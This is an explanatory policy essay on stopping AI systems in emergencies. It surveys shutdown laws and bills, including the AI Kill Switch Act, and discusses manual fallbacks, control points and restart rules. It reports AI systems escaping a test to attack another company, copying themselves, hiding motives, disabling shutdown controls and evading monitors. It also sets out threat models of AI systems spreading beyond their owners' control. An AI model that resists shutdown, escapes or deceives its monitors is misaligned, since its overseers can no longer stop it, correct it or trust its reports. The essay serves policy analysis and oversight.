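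The database is biased because it contains only incidents that became public. A waterworks operator who corrects a pump speed in time has little reason to report it, so the true share of faults that people stop could be much higher than 20%. Some harms also happen all at once. When somebody publishes a deepfake, the AI system may have finished its work before anyone could stop it.

Perez found few incidents involving agents, and he counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents, so his results provide limited evidence about language models that control pumps. He also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems. Such systems could still lack technical stops, since a company can withdraw its driverless cars after a crash even if nobody could have halted the car in time to prevent it.

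### Manual controls and service without AI

Perez proposes preparing for a stop that fails, comes too late or halts only part of a system. He calls for redundant ways of stopping and fallbacks that don't depend on AI. The kitchen with the overheating oven, for instance, needed a mechanical stop.

The waterworks equivalent is the switch from "remote" to "local", along with a stop button on each pump. Neither should need a password, a network or a working agent. As at a substation, intruders could use them too, so the waterworks needs locks and an alarm that sounds when someone turns the switch. An intruder who turned the switch would mostly just waste some electricity, because the pumps would keep running under the simple rule. An intruder could do more harm with the stop buttons, though the reservoir gives staff several hours to respond.

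Stopping an AI system doesn't restore a service that has already failed. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants take days to recover. He notes that such a loss can happen without AI, as when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. A town whose reservoir holds 12 hours of water would need other supplies, such as a connection to a neighbouring network or water tankers.

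Staff also have to be able to run the service without the AI. CISA and its partners suggest training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors or a machine's vibration, to help them keep their manual skills. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the trade group OT Cyber Coalition, calls for making resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. It cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The coalition represents the industrial security business and has an interest in such figures, and "fully" is a demanding standard. Even so, the desalination plants in Perez's scenario would be out of service for more than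 48 hours.

Practising without the agent costs little by comparison. If the agent saves the waterworks £120,000 a year in electricity, running without it one day a month would give up about £4,000 of that. Each practice day would also test the switch and the simple reservoir rule. One day wouldn't show whether staff could keep going for a third, so the waterworks should occasionally run a longer exercise with the normal number of people on each shift.

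## Who may order an AI system to be stopped

A waterworks can stop its own AI agent without asking anyone, but it can't stop the same model for other customers. If its managers ignore a fault, outsiders may have no way to make them act. A law on stopping AI systems has to settle whether a system must have a working stop, who may order its use, and who decides when the system may run again. A law that settles only one of these questions might require a stop button but give no official the power to order its use, or let a minister order a stop that the company can't carry out.

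Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. None fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when operation may resume. The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, so it doesn't count Texas's power to suspend the authorisation of an unsafe driverless vehicle.

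Only three of the seven, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, cover an AI system in operation. The other four cover a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires an AI company to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else.

The table compares those three laws with three American bills, including the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

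| Text | Status | Must the system have a stop? | Who may order or carry out a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duty does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if it is high-risk | The person assigned to oversee it |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The science minister may recommend one | The head of any central government agency |
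| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Not expressly | Developers, providers and the responsible state agency |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, for the models it covered | The developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest commercial systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | Yes, for advanced models | The company |

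### Europe, Korea and Vietnam

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

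No public authority may use the stop button. A company must suspend a high-risk system it uses if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. National regulators can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system within 15 working days at most. A recall can include disabling systems already in use. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

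These powers suit a defective product better than an agent that is doing harm now, such as the one in the waterworks example, which would have made the reservoir overflow in three hours. Perez also points out that the Act sets the order in which companies and regulators must inform one another, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

Korea's 2020 law lets officials act sooner. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt emergency shutdown, so an urgent request could reach a company that has never built the control.

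Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no organisation to support it. The exception for good cause could add further delay, since a hospital supplier might reasonably object that a stop would endanger patients, and the provision does not specify who would settle the dispute. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to carry out emergency shutdowns, which suggests that the technical method is still unsettled.

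Vietnam divides the responsibilities more clearly than any other country in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible state agency can require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

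The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the technology to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

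The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of the following had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment, by the system, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
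- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would check compliance by audit or inspection. The EU requires less, and Perez notes that no other proposal requires companies to preserve weights and operating data.

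The bill's list of triggers has gaps. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill the Secretary could use it only after an incident. That incident could be an early warning, such as a system resisting shutdown, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for deaths. However, the bill excludes structured testing, and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The exclusion is probably better read as ending when the agents left the test environment, but the bill should make this explicit.

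The definition of lost control does not require a minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant that persistently pursued the wrong goal might meet it without hurting anyone. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the company and the Secretary could disagree about what was proportionate.

The bill also doesn't expressly require companies to test their stop controls. If a technical defect led to a violation, the company could avoid a penalty by correcting it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a missing form, but if the defect is in a stop control, 30 days is a long time in an emergency. Regular drills would find such defects earlier.

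Perez records that the bill had gone to a House subcommittee but had not become law by 4 October 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had a week to act before a break lasting until after the midterm elections.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the company that developed a model decide whether to stop it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul did. Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Paul's objection did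 not defeat the bill, but the day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would let the government act before an incident, though the power would apply to the company's development work.

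California came closest to requiring a stop control by law with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain large models to be able to shut down training, the model itself and every modified version they controlled. They would also have had to set the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

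A later California law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives them to get round their controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to stop the model, so an official who learned of the danger might only be able to ask the company to stop it.

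### The case for a public power

A company that runs an AI system usually knows the most about it and can stop it fastest, but it loses money by doing so. Existing laws often leave the company to decide whether a danger is serious enough to stop the system. Perez cites the EU's duty to suspend use as an example. The company using the system must judge the risk, but it depends on the provider for the instructions and most of the information about how the system works.

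A public authority could act on behalf of people outside the company, who may be harmed without having agreed to the risk. It could also combine reports from several companies. A bank might ignore one odd payment, but a regulator with twenty similar reports would have reason to act.

Governments that lack a specific power to stop an AI system may use other powers instead. The US government relied on export controls for the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A law written for the purpose could require the government to give reasons, act proportionately and allow a quick appeal.

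In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that governments should prepare for emergencies as well as for a planned international halt to dangerous AI development. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. They propose four kinds of measure for emergencies such as an AI system running in a data centre outside its owner's control, or a criminal using one for a large cyberattack.

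| Purpose | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find the system | Trace its internet address | Many copies may be running on home computers |
| Limit its spread | Have cloud companies and online banks check customers' identities | Legitimate customers must also prove who they are |
| Shut it down | Switch off the data centre | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Limit the damage | Install circuit breakers in markets and power grids | Each industry needs its own |

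One proposal for stopping systems that have spread beyond data centres is to research last resorts, such as cutting parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. These measures would also cut off hospitals and water pumps, so they could easily do more harm than the AI system. The case for emergency shutdown is more convincing for data centres, where Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to controls that monitor chips or switch them off. A government could start by listing the large sites and the people who can shut each one down.

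Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development. They argue that waiting would require more intrusive measures, because officials would then have to control models that had already spread. Their argument supports securing models early, but it doesn't show how much power officials need over ordinary commercial services.

### There is no single switch

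Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. As at the waterworks, different companies usually control them, so a stop at one can leave work continuing at another. The term "kill switch" can mislead because it suggests one control that stops everything.

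The bill's supporters have a partial answer to this feasibility objection. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order with its own controls, not through a universal switch in a government building. The order might only slow the system or restrict one of its abilities.

But the bill mostly covers the model and access to it. It has no measures aimed at the servers, processors or power supply, and it doesn't set an order for the steps. Perez would let the responsible agency give emergency orders to companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to tools. Each company would follow a plan agreed before deployment. He also suggests delaying some irreversible actions, such as holding a large transfer for an hour so that a person can cancel it.

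A capable model might also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown controls. The bill treats such resistance as grounds for an order, but the order can work only if the company has a control that the model can't defeat, such as cutting power to its servers.

Officials also have to know which company to contact. Hugging Face stopped the July attack itself, without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, no official could have known to order OpenAI to stop them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, would have the federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. Those guidelines would make a power to order stops more useful.

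### Services that depend on the model would fail

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill wouldn't cover a small company that makes such software, but an order to stop a covered model would still disable any software that relied on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise noted that the bill raised concerns about business continuity.

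Knowing whether a hospital can manage without the model does not settle whether an official has the authority to impose that loss on a hospital that has done nothing wrong.

An official can reduce the loss with a graduated response, such as ordering the company to suspend the accounts behind an attack while others keep working, or to move customers to an earlier version of the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider such measures, and the danger to critical infrastructure, when writing the rules for companies. It doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. A better bill would also make the Secretary weigh the harm an emergency order could do.

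The services also need to make their own preparations, since a model can fail without any government order. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running through an AI interruption. A hospital might have to keep assessing emergency patients but be allowed to stop scheduling routine appointments. This would cost money even in years without a stop, so it makes most sense for services where an outage of a few hours could endanger people.

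### Attack and misuse

If criminals could send a false stop order, they might shut down a service that millions of people use. The bill's design limits this risk. The Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to companies' servers, so an intruder in its network couldn't switch the models off from there. Companies can already shut down their own services, so the law would mainly add a new source of instructions. They would need to authenticate each order, for example with a digital signature, and check that the sender had the authority to issue it.

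One objection to the authority itself is that a genuine official could misuse it. A Secretary might stop a company's model because its owner had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. The Secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

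The maximum fine for breaching an emergency order is $20 million a day, which is a heavier penalty for a small company than for a large one. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model, the minimum for coverage, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine could be nearly 15 times its daily income. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order.

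If orders must take effect quickly, a company will sometimes have to obey a mistaken one for several days. Court review and a mandatory report to Congress are useful safeguards, but they work slowly. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from disclosure laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

### Copies abroad

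If a company runs its model itself, a domestic order to stop the model can also end service to foreign customers, because the company can switch it off everywhere. The order can't easily stop a copy that somebody else runs in another country, whether that copy was stolen or downloaded from weights the developer published.

Stopping an AI system abroad is difficult partly because US officials can't normally give orders to foreign data centres. Agreements between governments could help, but some copies of the system may still be hard to find. Barnett and colleagues concede that it might be impossible to track down a system that has spread widely.

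International cooperation can be useful even without legal powers. After the Conficker worm began spreading in late 2008, antivirus companies and internet registries voluntarily worked together to contain it. However, one participant said the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would quit. A company that profits from running a copied model would have even less reason to cooperate.

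Some researchers propose processors that stop unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. This could stop machines abroad without anyone having to find each copy of an AI system. But a missed renewal could also stop services that are working properly, much as an expired certificate can make an alert receiver reject a real warning. Barnett and colleagues also judge that the technology for controls built into chips is not ready.

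Preventing copies from spreading is therefore more promising than trying to stop them afterwards. Companies can protect their models' weights from theft and avoid publishing those of especially dangerous models. But published weights let researchers examine a model and let businesses keep using it if its developer withdraws it. Even without these measures, a domestic power to order a stop remains useful, because many harmful systems may never leave their developer's servers.

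### Deciding when a system may run again

No law or policy in Perez's survey specifies who may return a stopped AI system to service, or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap. Orders issued under the Act have no time limit, so a company that had repaired its model might still have to persuade the Secretary or a court to let it resume.

Perez proposes that each emergency order should state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the government shows that it is still needed. The order should also list the conditions for restarting the system and name who may certify that the company has met them. This would move the burden of proof to the government and prevent an emergency stop from becoming a permanent ban without a proper decision.

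The expiry of a stop order should only permit a restart, like resetting the stop button on a machine. The company would still have to check the system and start it deliberately.

Since the company has a financial reason to restart quickly, someone independent should confirm the repair. For example, if the system was ordered to stop because an agent evaded its monitor, an outside evaluator could repeat the task that exposed the problem. The company could then restore access to a few customers first and keep the ability to stop the system again.
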